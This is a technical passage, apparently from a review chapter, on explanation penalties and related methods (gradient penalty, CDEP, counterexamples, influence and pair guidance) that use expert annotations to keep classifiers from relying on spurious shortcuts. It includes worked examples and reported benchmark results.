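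|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.001 |

By the end of training, a network is usually confident about most of its training examples. A penalty on the gradient of the probabilities would then have almost no effect, and the network could reduce it further by becoming more confident, without relying any less on the marked feature. This may be why Ross and colleagues found that penalising the gradient of log probabilities worked best. By the same reasoning, using the sum of log probabilities over all labels should work better than using the log probability of the predicted label alone, whose gradient has the factor 1 − p and so also shrinks as the network becomes more confident. In practice, they found the two about equally good, with slightly more stable results for the sum.

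The drawback is that examples the classifier is unsure about contribute little to the penalty. At p = 0.6 the squared factor is 0.04, about a twenty-fifth of its value for a confident prediction, even though a small influence from a spurious feature is most likely to change the predicted label when the classifier is unsure. The penalty still affects these examples indirectly, because the classifier uses the same weights for every example.

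The penalty can also miss a marked feature's influence when K is greater than 2. For example, three labels might have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a marked feature might raise the second logit and lower the third at the same rate. The second and third labels both have the factor 1 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.25, so their contributions cancel and the penalty at that point is zero, even though the feature moves probability from the third label to the second. Penalising the gradient for each label separately would avoid this cancellation. Ross and colleagues mention that extension but did not try it.

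### A linear example

A classifier with two features is enough to see how the penalty changes the outcome of training. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The intended feature equals the label, x₁ = y, and the spurious feature equals twice the label, x₂ = 2y. The classifier computes the score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin of an example is yz, which is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the classifier is more confident. On every training example the margin is

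yz = w₁ + 2w₂

Suppose training continues until the margin is 5, which gives the correct label a probability of about 0.993. Many pairs of weights give this margin, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). They all have the same cross-entropy, so only the other terms of the loss can distinguish them.

Without an explanation penalty, weight decay leads training to the pair with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is (1, 2), with a sum of squares of 5. The pair (5, 0), which uses only the intended feature, has a sum of 25. The spurious feature gets more weight because its values are twice as large, so each unit of weight on it adds twice as much to the margin. It supplies 4 of the 5 units of margin. If the spurious feature is reversed in deployment, so that x₂ = −2y, the margin becomes 1 − 4 = −3, and every prediction is wrong.

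Now let an expert mark x₂ in every example. Because the margin stays at 5, the factor (1 − 2p)² has the same value, about 0.97, for all of them. The penalty is therefore a constant times w₂². Write μ for the ratio of that constant to the strength of weight decay. Training then minimises w₁² + (1 + μ)w₂² while keeping w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and the solution is

w₁ = 5(1 + μ)/(5 + μ), w₂ = 10/(5 + μ)

| Penalty relative to weight decay, μ | w₁ | w₂ | Margin in training | Margin when x₂ is reversed |
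|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 95 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.6 |

As μ grows, the weights approach (5, 0), and the effect of reversing the spurious feature on the margin shrinks toward zero. A penalty with μ below 3 reduces reliance on the spurious feature, but the classifier still gets every reversed example wrong. Accuracy on ordinary test data is 100% in every row, so it can't be used to find the μ at which the classifier starts getting reversed examples right.

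A classifier can prefer the larger feature even without the weight decay that the example depends on. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a similar task in which the intended feature always equals the label and the shortcut agrees with it in 90% of training examples. They multiplied the shortcut by a constant B and added many features of pure noise. When some linear classifier can label all the training data correctly, ordinary gradient descent moves towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Puli and colleagues proved that these weights almost certainly depend more on the shortcut than on the intended feature, given enough data, few enough exceptions to the shortcut, enough noise features and a large enough B. The classifier uses the shortcut for most examples and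 memorises the noise in the exceptions. With B = 10, 300 features and 1,000 training examples, the classifier labelled all the training data correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% when the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that push all margins towards the same value. A shortcut with exceptions produces unequal margins, so these losses can discourage it without annotations. They would not help in the two-feature example, where the shortcut has no exceptions in training and (1, 2) gives every example the same margin as (5, 0). Nothing in the data favours the intended feature there, so an expert has to supply that information.

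### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ₁ if the validation data contain the same spurious feature as the training data. In the linear example, every value of λ₁ would give perfect validation accuracy, and on real data λ₁ = 0 might well give the highest.

Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ without using validation accuracy, by increasing λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size. The aim is a penalty large enough to move training away from solutions that use marked features to fit the labels, but not so large that the labels no longer affect training. When they varied λ₁, test accuracy was highest where the two terms were initially similar in size, and a value ten times too large or too small made little difference. The rule gave λ₁ = 1,000 for most of their experiments.

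That number is specific to their data, because a derivative depends on the units of the feature. If a developer records pixel brightness from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 255, the gradients become 255 times larger and their squares about 65,000 times larger. Matching the sizes of the two terms adjusts automatically for the units and for the number of features the expert marks. But matching is only a rule of thumb, supported by experiments on small networks, and equal sizes may not be enough to remove a given shortcut. In the linear example, the result depended on the size of the penalty relative to weight decay.

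If λ₁ is far too high, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the network does no better than random guessing. The linear classifier would not have this problem, because setting w₂ to zero removes the penalty without constraining w₁. In a neural network, marked and unmarked features pass through the same hidden layers, so shrinking the response to one can shrink the response to the other. The derivation above suggests that the network could also fail by giving every label the same probability for every input, which makes the penalty zero.

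A shifted validation set makes it much easier to choose the penalty's strength. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, added the shortcuts to their images themselves, so they could choose each penalty's strength by accuracy on a shifted test set. Even then, the explanation penalties they tried gained at most 1.6 percentage points on average. Few developers dealing with a real shortcut have such a set, and those who do might prefer to train on it.

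### The experiments of 2017

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on small networks with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, or about 41,000 weights for the digit pictures. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what the method can do when the marks are exact.

The simplest test used artificial pictures of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore use either rule to tell the classes apart. Without annotations, it learned the corner rule whatever its random starting weights.

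When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset. Only 50 were needed when every batch (the 256 examples used for one training step) included some of them. With 50 annotated examples among roughly 20,000, a random batch would contain fewer than one on average, so the penalty would be absent from many steps.

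As the researchers raised λ₁ or annotated more examples, the largest gradients moved gradually from the corners to the top row, and over a wide range of settings the network used both rules. A network trained with an expert's marks can therefore still rely partly on the rule the expert rejected.

The evidence for the switch came from input gradients, which the penalty also reduces, but a related experiment gives some independent support. The researchers varied the number of training examples and found that marking the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until there was enough data. This would be expected if the network had to learn the top-row rule, which is probably harder because three pixels can have different colours in 24 ways, whereas four corners can match in only four. With everything except the corners marked, the network needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy, compared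 with almost 10,000 without annotations. Whether annotations reduce or increase the amount of data needed can therefore depend on whether they direct the network towards an easy rule or exclude it.

Decoy MNIST offers stronger evidence because it has a shifted test set. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch is 255 − 25y for digit y, so a zero has a white patch and a nine has a dark grey one. In the test pictures, the shade is random. On digits without patches, the network scored 96% on the test set. When trained on the decoy pictures, it scored 99.6% in training but only 55% on the shifted test. Penalising the gradient on the patches raised its score on the shifted test to the 96% baseline. The random shades would have misled a network that still relied on them, so the penalty changed what the network used and not just how its explanations looked.

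The unpenalised score of 55% also shows that the network had learned something from the digits, since guessing would have given about 10%. Ross and colleagues' explanation is that the shortcut was fairly complicated, because the patch moved between corners, while the digits were fairly simple. The network was already learning both rules, so the penalty had to make it rely less on the patch and more on the digits, which is easier than making it learn a rule from scratch.

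On Iris-Cancer, Ross and colleagues' dataset of joined flower and tumour measurements, the unpenalised network's accuracy had dropped from 92% to 81% without the four flower features. After the researchers marked those features as irrelevant in every training example, accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without them. The flower features always occupy the same four columns, so a developer could have deleted those columns and trained on the rest. The penalty is more useful in cases like Decoy MNIST, where the feature to ignore varies from example to example.

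### Where the penalty falls short

In all three experiments, the researchers knew exactly which features to mark because they had built the alternative rules into the data. They acknowledge that a mask can be hard to write down when single features mean little to a person. An expert can mark the word "edu" in a discussion post, but would find it much harder to mark one pixel among thousands or one number in a word embedding (a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning). They add that annotation always takes effort, and that sometimes nobody knows the right explanation. They designed find-another-explanation, their procedure for training several different classifiers, for cases where the right explanation is unknown.

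They also describe input gradients as a first-order approximation, accurate only close to the input. The penalty has the same limit because it is applied only at the training examples. This does not matter in the linear example, since a linear score has the same slope everywhere. But a more flexible classifier's score can have zero slope in the irrelevant features at every training example and still change steeply with them between examples.

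Decoy MNIST shows how this could happen. In training, the patch has only ten shades, spaced 25 grey levels apart. A network could learn a step function of the shade, flat at each of the ten values and rising halfway between them. Its gradient on the patch would then be zero in every training picture, so it would incur no penalty while still using the patch to predict the digit. The 2017 network evidently did not learn such a function, probably because small networks with weight decay tend to learn smoother ones.

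Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) confirmed this worry with a theorem in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They considered a flexible type of regression with two inputs, the second irrelevant, and required the slope along the second input to be zero at every training point. They proved that changing the second input still changes the output by at least an amount that depends on how quickly the fitted function may vary. That amount becomes negligible only when the function is very smooth in every direction, including the relevant one. They also trained a small network with the gradient penalty on a two-dimensional dataset. With little weight decay, the boundary between the labels ran in the right direction near each training point but curved in between, whereas with strong weight decay it was straight.

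Heo and colleagues' harder version of Decoy MNIST shows a drawback of smoothing. Each picture contained a digit and a coloured decoy side by side, in random order, and in the test pictures the decoy indicated a wrong digit. The gradient penalty raised accuracy from 15.1% to 72.5%, but accuracy on the worst digit was only 46.2%. Heo and colleagues then measured the gradients of the best penalised network. The typical gradient on the decoy was about 0.002, which on its own would suggest that the network hardly used the decoy, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. The penalty had reduced the network's response to both, which they attribute to too much smoothing.

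The same study applied the penalty to photographs of skin lesions, in which about half of the non-cancerous lesions have a coloured patch beside them and none of the cancerous ones do. Accuracy on non-cancerous lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, while accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Part of that fall may have occurred because the classifier relied less on the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, a shortcut that catches many cancers but also raises false alarms about harmless lesions without a patch. Even so, the corrected classifier misses more cancers, and a clinic would at least have to adjust the threshold at which it raises an alarm.

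Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, suggest a less favourable explanation. In their experiments on skin lesions, the 2017 penalty left the network insensitive to both marked and unmarked regions, so it learned poorly from either. Average accuracy across groups of images fell from 82.0% to 72.5%, although accuracy on the worst group rose from 51.7% to 63.0%.

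Ghitu and colleagues also repeated the Decoy MNIST test. Their unpenalised network scored 63.9%, the 2017 penalty raised this to 92.2%, and a later version that also keeps the gradient small in a region around each training example reached 97.0%. The original penalty therefore still accounts for most of the improvement on this dataset. But with that penalty, accuracy on the worst group of pictures fell quickly as fewer pictures were annotated, which seems at odds with the 50 examples that were enough for the coloured squares. The two tests also differed in weight decay, which Ghitu and colleagues scaled down with the number of masks. Their network therefore lost smoothing along with annotations, and Heo and colleagues argue that the gradient penalty depends on that smoothing to work between training examples.

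## Other ways to train on an expert's marks

Developers can use an expert's marks without the gradient penalty. They can keep the annotation mask but penalise a different explanation, such as one that measures the effect of a whole region instead of tiny changes to single pixels. They can also leave the loss alone and use the marks to edit the training examples. Sometimes an expert finds it easier to mark what should matter, or to supply pairs of examples that differ only in the unwanted feature.

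### Penalising a whole region

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which penalises the joint contribution of a group of features. It splits a network's logits into two parts,

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

where β is the contribution of the group and γ is everything else. The calculation starts with the marked pixels in one part and the remaining pixels in the other, and carries both parts through the network layer by layer. A linear layer can process the parts separately, but a nonlinear layer needs a rule for dividing its output between them, so β is an estimate. For a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the contribution of x₂ is simply w₂x₂.

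The penalty is

λ Σ_i Σ_S ‖β(x_i,S) − t_i,S‖₁

For each training example i, the expert names one or more groups of features S and gives a target t for each group's contribution, usually zero. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over the labels.

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on the skin-lesion photographs in which only benign lesions have coloured patches beside them. A program made the masks by dividing each picture into areas of similar colour and picking out those that differed strongly from the typical colour of light skin. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for the uncorrected network and 0.89 for the network trained with CDEP. Dropping the training images with patches, which needs no new loss, gave 0.88, so CDEP was only slightly better.

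The gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75. This result is weak evidence of how well the penalty could do, because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and try few settings. CDEP avoids the second backward pass that the gradient penalty requires, so it is well suited to large pretrained networks in which developers retrain only the last few layers. It doesn't save time or memory when all of a small network is trained. On Decoy MNIST, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 4.7 with neither, and CDEP also used the most memory.

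CDEP can also discourage a classifier from using a property that no mask can isolate. In one test, each digit had its own colour in training, and the test pictures had inverted colours. The same pixels carry both colour and shape, so masking them would remove both. But a single pixel shows colour but not shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels but not those of combinations. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is still poor, while the gradient penalty had no effect.

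CDEP worked better on text. The researchers added the word "text" to every positive film review and "video" to every negative one. On reviews without this pattern, CDEP raised accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4%.

CDEP corrects only what the expert marks. After the correction for patches, the network still relied on rulers, which appeared in roughly 13% of the malignant pictures and 5% of the benign ones.

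### Averaging gradients between examples

The gradient penalty applies only at the training examples, so a network can satisfy it and still respond to a marked feature between them. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed in 2019, take in some of that space. For feature d, the explanation is the average of

(x_d − x′_d) ∂f/∂x_d, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

over randomly chosen training examples x′ and random numbers α between 0 and 1. Each derivative is thus taken somewhere on the line between two examples. If a network's output is flat at every shade of grey in the training pictures but rises between them, a penalty on expected gradients should detect the rise. Multiplying by x_d − x′_d also means that the result does not depend on the feature's units, as a plain gradient does.

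The expert can supply the same mask as before, or a general preference, such as for neighbouring pixels to have similar importance. In tests by Rieger and colleagues, expected gradients took more computation than the gradient penalty but scored lower on Decoy MNIST, at 97.8% compared with 99.0%. On the coloured digits it reached 10%, but only because the network gave every picture the same label. It was too slow and needed too much memory to run on the skin lesions.

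### Penalising influence on training

*Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) bases its penalty on influence functions. These estimate how the result of training would change if a training example were slightly different, whereas input gradients describe a network that has already been trained.

An exact influence function requires inverting a matrix with a row and column for every weight in the network. Shao and colleagues leave out this matrix and keep the term ∇_x∇_θ L, which measures how a change in each input feature would alter the gradient that training follows. They multiply this term by the input gradient and sum the squared product over the marked features. The resulting penalty targets features that affect both the prediction and the direction of training.

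The expert marks irrelevant features with 1, as before, and can mark relevant ones with −1. But the published formula squares the mask, so −1 has the same effect as 1, and it is unclear from the formula how marking relevant features would help.

Shao and colleagues tested the result by randomising parts of the input. In their first task, the network had to distinguish horses from dogs in photographs, and a source tag in the corner identified many of the horses. With the tag area randomised, accuracy was 71% without correction, 81% with the gradient penalty and 84% with the influence penalty. With everything except the tag area randomised, accuracy was 74% without correction, 65% with the gradient penalty and 76% with the influence penalty. By this measure, the influence penalty improved the network's use of the animal without reducing its use of the tag.

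The second task was to recognise diseased leaves. The influence penalty raised accuracy from 50% to 62% when the background was randomised, and lowered it from 70% to 51% when the leaf was randomised. The network had largely stopped using the background, but it had not learned to recognise the disease well.

### Randomising the marked region

Teso and Kersting (2019) used an expert's marks to make new training examples. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) describe the procedure in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. The expert marks a part of the input that an explanation wrongly shows as relevant. The developer then adds one or more copies of the example, called counterexamples, that have the same label but a different value for the marked part. The new value can be random, a fixed alternative or the value from another example of the same class, though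 the last option would not help if the shortcut looks the same throughout the class.

When counterexamples are added to the training data, the ordinary loss penalizes reliance on the spurious feature, as the explicit penalty does. For example, the two-feature linear classifier with weights (1, 2) would mislabel every copy in which the spurious feature is reversed, and the cross-entropy would rise sharply.

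This method works with any classifier, including those without gradients, such as decision trees. It is suitable when the developer can change the marked part without damaging anything else.

Schramowski and colleagues tested this method on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing pictures with the same telltale patches as Decoy MNIST. Accuracy on the shifted test set was 48% without correction, 82% with one counterexample per picture and 85% with three or five. The gradient penalty also reached 85%. More counterexamples help because the original pictures, whose patches still indicate the right class, stay in the training set. If the counterexamples' random shades come from the same ten as the originals, the patch indicates the right class in 55% of the training pictures with one counterexample per picture, but in only 25% with five.

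### A plant scientist corrects a disease classifier

Schramowski and colleagues put these corrections in a loop they call explanatory interactive learning. In each round, the system picks an example and shows the user the classifier's prediction and an explanation for it. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part, and the system turns the mark into a mask or a set of counterexamples. The system then retrains the classifier and starts another round, until the classifier is good enough or the budget for questions runs out.

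Their main case was Cercospora leaf spot, a disease of sugar beet. The team cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel), and photographed them over five days with a camera that recorded many wavelengths, including some beyond visible light. The dataset contained 2,410 samples, of which 504 were healthy. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

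A network trained on the full range of wavelengths reached a balanced accuracy of 99% (the average of its accuracies on healthy and infected leaves). The researchers found this suspicious for such a difficult task, so they examined the network with Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from one of the last layers. For infected samples, the heatmaps highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements showed that the agar reflected light differently under infected leaves than under healthy ones.

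A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers applied this rule to every picture, using a mask that marked everything except the leaf. This simulated the interaction with the expert, so they did not collect corrections round by round. They retrained the network with a version of the gradient penalty that acts on the layer used for the heatmaps.

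Balanced accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, as expected when a network stops using a useful shortcut. The heatmaps now highlighted the leaf, and often the spots. But they are weak evidence that the network had changed, because the penalty acts on the same layer as the heatmaps and the researchers had chosen its strength by looking at the heatmaps.

A separate test is more convincing. The team had no test images free of the shortcut, so they replaced the background with an average colour. When that colour was the average of the background areas, balanced accuracy was 81% for the original network and 87% for the corrected one. When it was the average of the whole images, balanced accuracy was 50% for the original and 82% for the corrected network. The size of the benefit therefore depended heavily on the replacement colour, which may itself have confused the original network.

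The correction worked less well on ordinary colour images. Balanced accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no penalty strength between 0.1 and 1,000 made the network ignore the background completely. Those images contain less information about the leaf, and some infected leaves look healthy in them. Marking what is irrelevant suits this kind of problem, because even an expert may not know which signs reveal an early infection.

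### Six methods on the same data

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six ways of using an expert's marks. One of them, HINT, rewards a network when its Grad-CAM heatmap highlights a region the expert has marked as relevant. The table gives accuracy on shifted test sets and the time for 50 epochs of training on Decoy MNIST.

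| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 96 s |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 492 s |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | 291 s |
| Influence penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 1,009 s |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | 451 s |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 286 s |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 178 s |

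On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, the gradient penalty did as well as training on pictures without patches, which gave 89.1% accuracy. The influence penalty and counterexamples came close. HINT did not help, perhaps because a network can highlight the clothing and still use the patch. The penalty results on the two decoy datasets are best cases, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by its accuracy on the test set.

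None of the methods clearly helped on skin lesions when tested on images without coloured patches. On a second test set, in which the benign lesions did have patches, every corrected network scored about 4 to 14 percentage points higher, compared with 4.6 points for the uncorrected one. Friedrich and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks still used the patches. The heatmaps improved nonetheless. With the Grad-CAM penalty, the share of the patch area that Grad-CAM highlighted fell from 35.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. The images may contain other shortcuts, since after one correction the heatmaps highlighted dark corners that nobody had marked.

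The researchers also varied the quality of the marks. When the masks covered only half of each patch, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 19.6 percentage points, nearly as much as with complete masks. Counterexamples raised it by only 6.7 points, compared with 20.0 with complete masks, because the uncovered half of the patch still revealed the digit. Counterexamples also needed many more annotated pictures than the gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen.

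Masks that covered neither the patch nor the digit should make no difference, but CDEP gained 17.8 points with them, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct masks. Its improvement on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that it used the expert's knowledge. One possible reason is that the researchers had set its strength to one million, which may have restrained the whole network whatever the mask covered. The influence penalty lost 22.1 points on average with the irrelevant masks, though its results varied widely between runs.

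The uncorrected network's 78.9% on Decoy MNIST is much higher than the 55% that Ross and colleagues reported in 2017. One difference is that Friedrich and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture and is generally better at recognising shapes. The 2017 network had two ordinary hidden layers and no such filters.

But the type of network cannot fully account for the difference, because Rieger and colleagues used an almost identical convolutional network and got 60.1% without correction. They also used weight decay, which Friedrich and colleagues do not mention, and other training settings may have differed, but neither paper explains the gap. The corrected networks all reach between about 96% and 99%, so the apparent benefit of a correction on this dataset depends mostly on the baseline. For example, the gradient penalty raised accuracy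 by about 20 points in one study and 39 in the other.

### Marking what should matter

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, ask the expert to mark a small region that is enough to justify the label. In one task, the classifier has to distinguish two very similar birds, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, and the expert marks the beak, which is larger in the grosbeak.

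They argue that adding an explanation penalty to the loss can make training pull in two directions at once, so that the two gradients partly cancel. Their method alternates between two steps instead. The first is an ordinary training step on the labels. In the second, the network processes the picture twice, once whole and once with everything outside the marked region blacked out. An extra linear layer, m, then learns to make the features of the whole picture resemble those of the marked region by minimising

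KL(softmax f(x′) ‖ softmax m(f(x)))

Here f is the part of the network that extracts features, x is the whole picture and x′ is the masked one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. This step changes only the weights of m, so it does not directly undo what the rest of the network has learned from the labels.

Tao and Shokri compared this with training on labels alone and with the gradient penalty, using very small training sets. The other two tasks used simple drawings. In one, the network had to tell upward-pointing triangles from downward-pointing ones, and in the other, foxes with triangular heads from cats with round ones. The researchers then added coloured or plain squares that indicated the label in the training pictures but were absent from the test pictures.

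| Task and number of training pictures | Squares in training | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes and cats, 1,000 | No | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Foxes and cats, 1,000 | Yes | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| Triangles, 100 | No | 68.7% | 64.3% | 87.4% |
| Triangles, 100 | Yes | 60.6% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| Birds, 60 | No | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |
| Birds, 60 | Yes | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

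The two-step method had the highest accuracy in all six comparisons. On the drawings, the squares still lowered its accuracy by 9 to 17.5 percentage points, so it reduced reliance on the shortcut without removing it. With squares in the fox and cat pictures, it scored 72.9% after training on 50 pictures and 72.8% after training on 1,000, so more data did not help.

The gradient penalty did little better than labels alone, and often did worse. The same penalty raised accuracy by 31 points on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, so it probably works poorly with a few dozen or a few hundred examples rather than in general. Tao and Shokri read the result too broadly when they take it as evidence that explanation penalties do not work well in practice, a claim for which they also cite Friedrich and colleagues.

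They also argue that marks can be cheaper than more data, at 1.2 cents to label a picture and another 3.6 cents to mark a region. Their results are mixed. For the triangles, 100 marked pictures gave slightly higher accuracy than 500 with labels only, and would cost less ($4.80 rather than $6.00). For the foxes and cats, 300 marked pictures gave slightly better results than 1,000 with labels only, but would cost more ($14.40 rather than $12.00). Marks are easier to justify when pictures are scarce, as with a rare disease, or when only an expert can supply the label.

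### Supplying pairs

Some unwanted features, such as colour, do not occupy a region of their own. In *Invariance Pair Guidance*, Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025) ask for pairs of examples that differ only in the unwanted feature, such as the same digit in red and in green. Each training step makes two updates. The first adjusts the network so that both examples in a pair produce similar internal features, weighted by how much each feature contributes to each label. The second is an ordinary update on the labels. If the network labels the two examples differently in too many pairs, the method makes the second update smaller than the first.

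They tested it on a set of bird photographs in which every waterbird in training appeared against water and every landbird against land. With only 124 pairs, accuracy on the network's worst combination of bird and background rose from 37.9% to 86.3%. Surner and colleagues quote accuracies of 41.0% to 56.1% from earlier work that penalized explanations falling outside a box around the bird, but they did not rerun those experiments. Some of the advantage probably comes from the pairs themselves, because they show the network waterbirds on land, which are missing from the training set. The researchers made the pairs by moving each bird to a different background, so a mask of the bird is useful here too.

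Good pairs are harder to make when the wanted and unwanted features are closely linked. In another test, the network had to recognise blond hair in portraits without relying on gender. An image-editing model made the pairs by changing the person's apparent gender, but it sometimes changed other things too. Training on these pairs raised the network's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 47.8% to 74.7%. A method that instead uses a gender label for every training picture reached 88.9%.

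## Whether a corrected explanation means a corrected classifier

As Ross and colleagues stated, explanation penalties rest on the assumption that if explanations faithfully describe what a classifier does, making them agree with expert knowledge should also change the classifier's behaviour. But training only has to lower the loss, and it can do that by changing the explanation much more than the behaviour. This may have happened when Friedrich and colleagues penalised Grad-CAM heatmaps of skin lesions, because the heatmaps almost stopped highlighting the coloured patches but accuracy stayed the same.

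To find out whether a correction worked, researchers need to measure accuracy on a shifted test set, reliance, plausibility and fidelity separately. Reliance is how much the classifier's predictions change when someone changes or removes a feature. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person expects the classifier to use, and fidelity is how well it matches what the classifier actually uses. An explanation penalty directly improves only plausibility.

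### How explanations can change while predictions stay the same

Suppose a feature x is 0 when a coloured patch is absent and 1 when it is present, and the classifier adds 2x to its score for one label. The derivative of the score with respect to x is 2. Now replace 2x with

2(3x² − 2x³)

This also equals 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, so the classifier's prediction for each picture is unchanged, including pictures in a shifted test set. But the derivative, 12x(1 − x), is zero at both values. As with the earlier step function of grey shades, the gradient vanishes even though the classifier relies on the patch as much as before.

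Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found something similar in text classifiers. They trained a language model to tell positive from negative film reviews, and penalised differences between the words people had highlighted and the words that received the most attention in the model's top layer. Attention weights determine how much each layer draws on each word. The researchers scored each explanation's agreement with the highlighted words as an AUC, where 50 means chance. Agreement for top-layer attention rose from 35.6 to 78.6. They also tested five explanations that the penalty did not target. Agreement rose from 59.0 to 64.5 for one of these and changed by at most 0.3 for the other four.

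The model could do this because its lower layers mix information between words, so it can gather what it needs from any word there and then attend to the highlighted words at the top. The penalised model also did slightly better on reviews from other sources, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly. Someone who saw only the better scores and attention maps could easily conclude that one had caused the other.

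Ferreira and colleagues then forced an explanation that covers all the model's layers to match the words people had highlighted. This time the other explanations changed too, one of them from 57.5 to 81.3, so the model probably did rely more on those words. But its scores fell on all five test sets, so a good classifier evidently needs more than the words people highlight.

A network can be trained to produce explanations that highlight a region useless for its task. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tips of cracks from measurements of how a material's surface deforms. For comparison, they trained some networks to produce heatmaps that highlighted a small square in the bottom-right corner. The heatmaps moved towards the corner, though the networks matched this target less closely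 than a sensible one, and the predictions did not get worse.

Conversely, classifiers that work differently can have similar explanations. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models of the same design to answer questions about grids of shapes, such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. One model had to learn the spatial relation. The other was trained only on pictures where every red square was to the left of the circle, so it could count the red squares and ignore the circle. Widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish the two models.

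### Four ways to use the same marks

An expert's marks can shape the explanation or the training pictures. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, did both in a system that answers questions about pictures. They added four objectives to the usual loss:

| Objective | What training encourages | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | No importance for regions marked as irrelevant | Explanation |
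| Alignment | An explanation similar to the expert's marks | Explanation |
| Sufficiency | The right answer when only the relevant regions are visible | Training pictures |
| Uncertainty | Equal probability for every answer when only irrelevant regions are visible | Training pictures |

Earlier researchers had found that penalties of this kind improved such systems even when the marks were random, which suggested that the gains did not come from the knowledge in the marks. Ying and colleagues therefore tested their method with random marks too. On computer-generated scenes, their method raised accuracy on a shifted test set from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random marks, accuracy fell to 33.3%, so the content of the marks mattered.

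More plausible explanations do not account for the improvement. Plausibility, measured as rank correlation with the marks, was 0.23 for the full method and 0.29 for the uncorrected model. Across all the models, average plausibility correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14 ± 0.19).

The pattern was clearer for individual questions once fidelity was taken into account. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation was as plausible as possible and about 12.5% of the time when it was as implausible as possible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. These correlations don't prove that better reasoning caused the right answers, but they suggest that plausibility means little until someone has checked fidelity.

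Ying and colleagues also measured how the models behaved when they saw only relevant regions, only irrelevant regions, or different mixtures of the two. Contrary to their expectation, adding these three measures to ordinary test accuracy did not improve predictions of accuracy on shifted data. The correlation with shifted accuracy was 0.863 for test accuracy alone and 0.852 with the measures added, possibly because the shifted test set differed in its mix of questions, whereas the measures concern the use of image regions. A reliance test is more likely to be informative if it changes the shortcut expected to fail.

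### A benchmark with known shortcuts

In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues tested the four objectives separately on three kinds of planted shortcut. They pasted clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST onto small photographs from CIFAR-10, and the classifier had to name the item of clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in a corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. It matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, but in only 10% of the shifted test set, which is chance level for ten classes.

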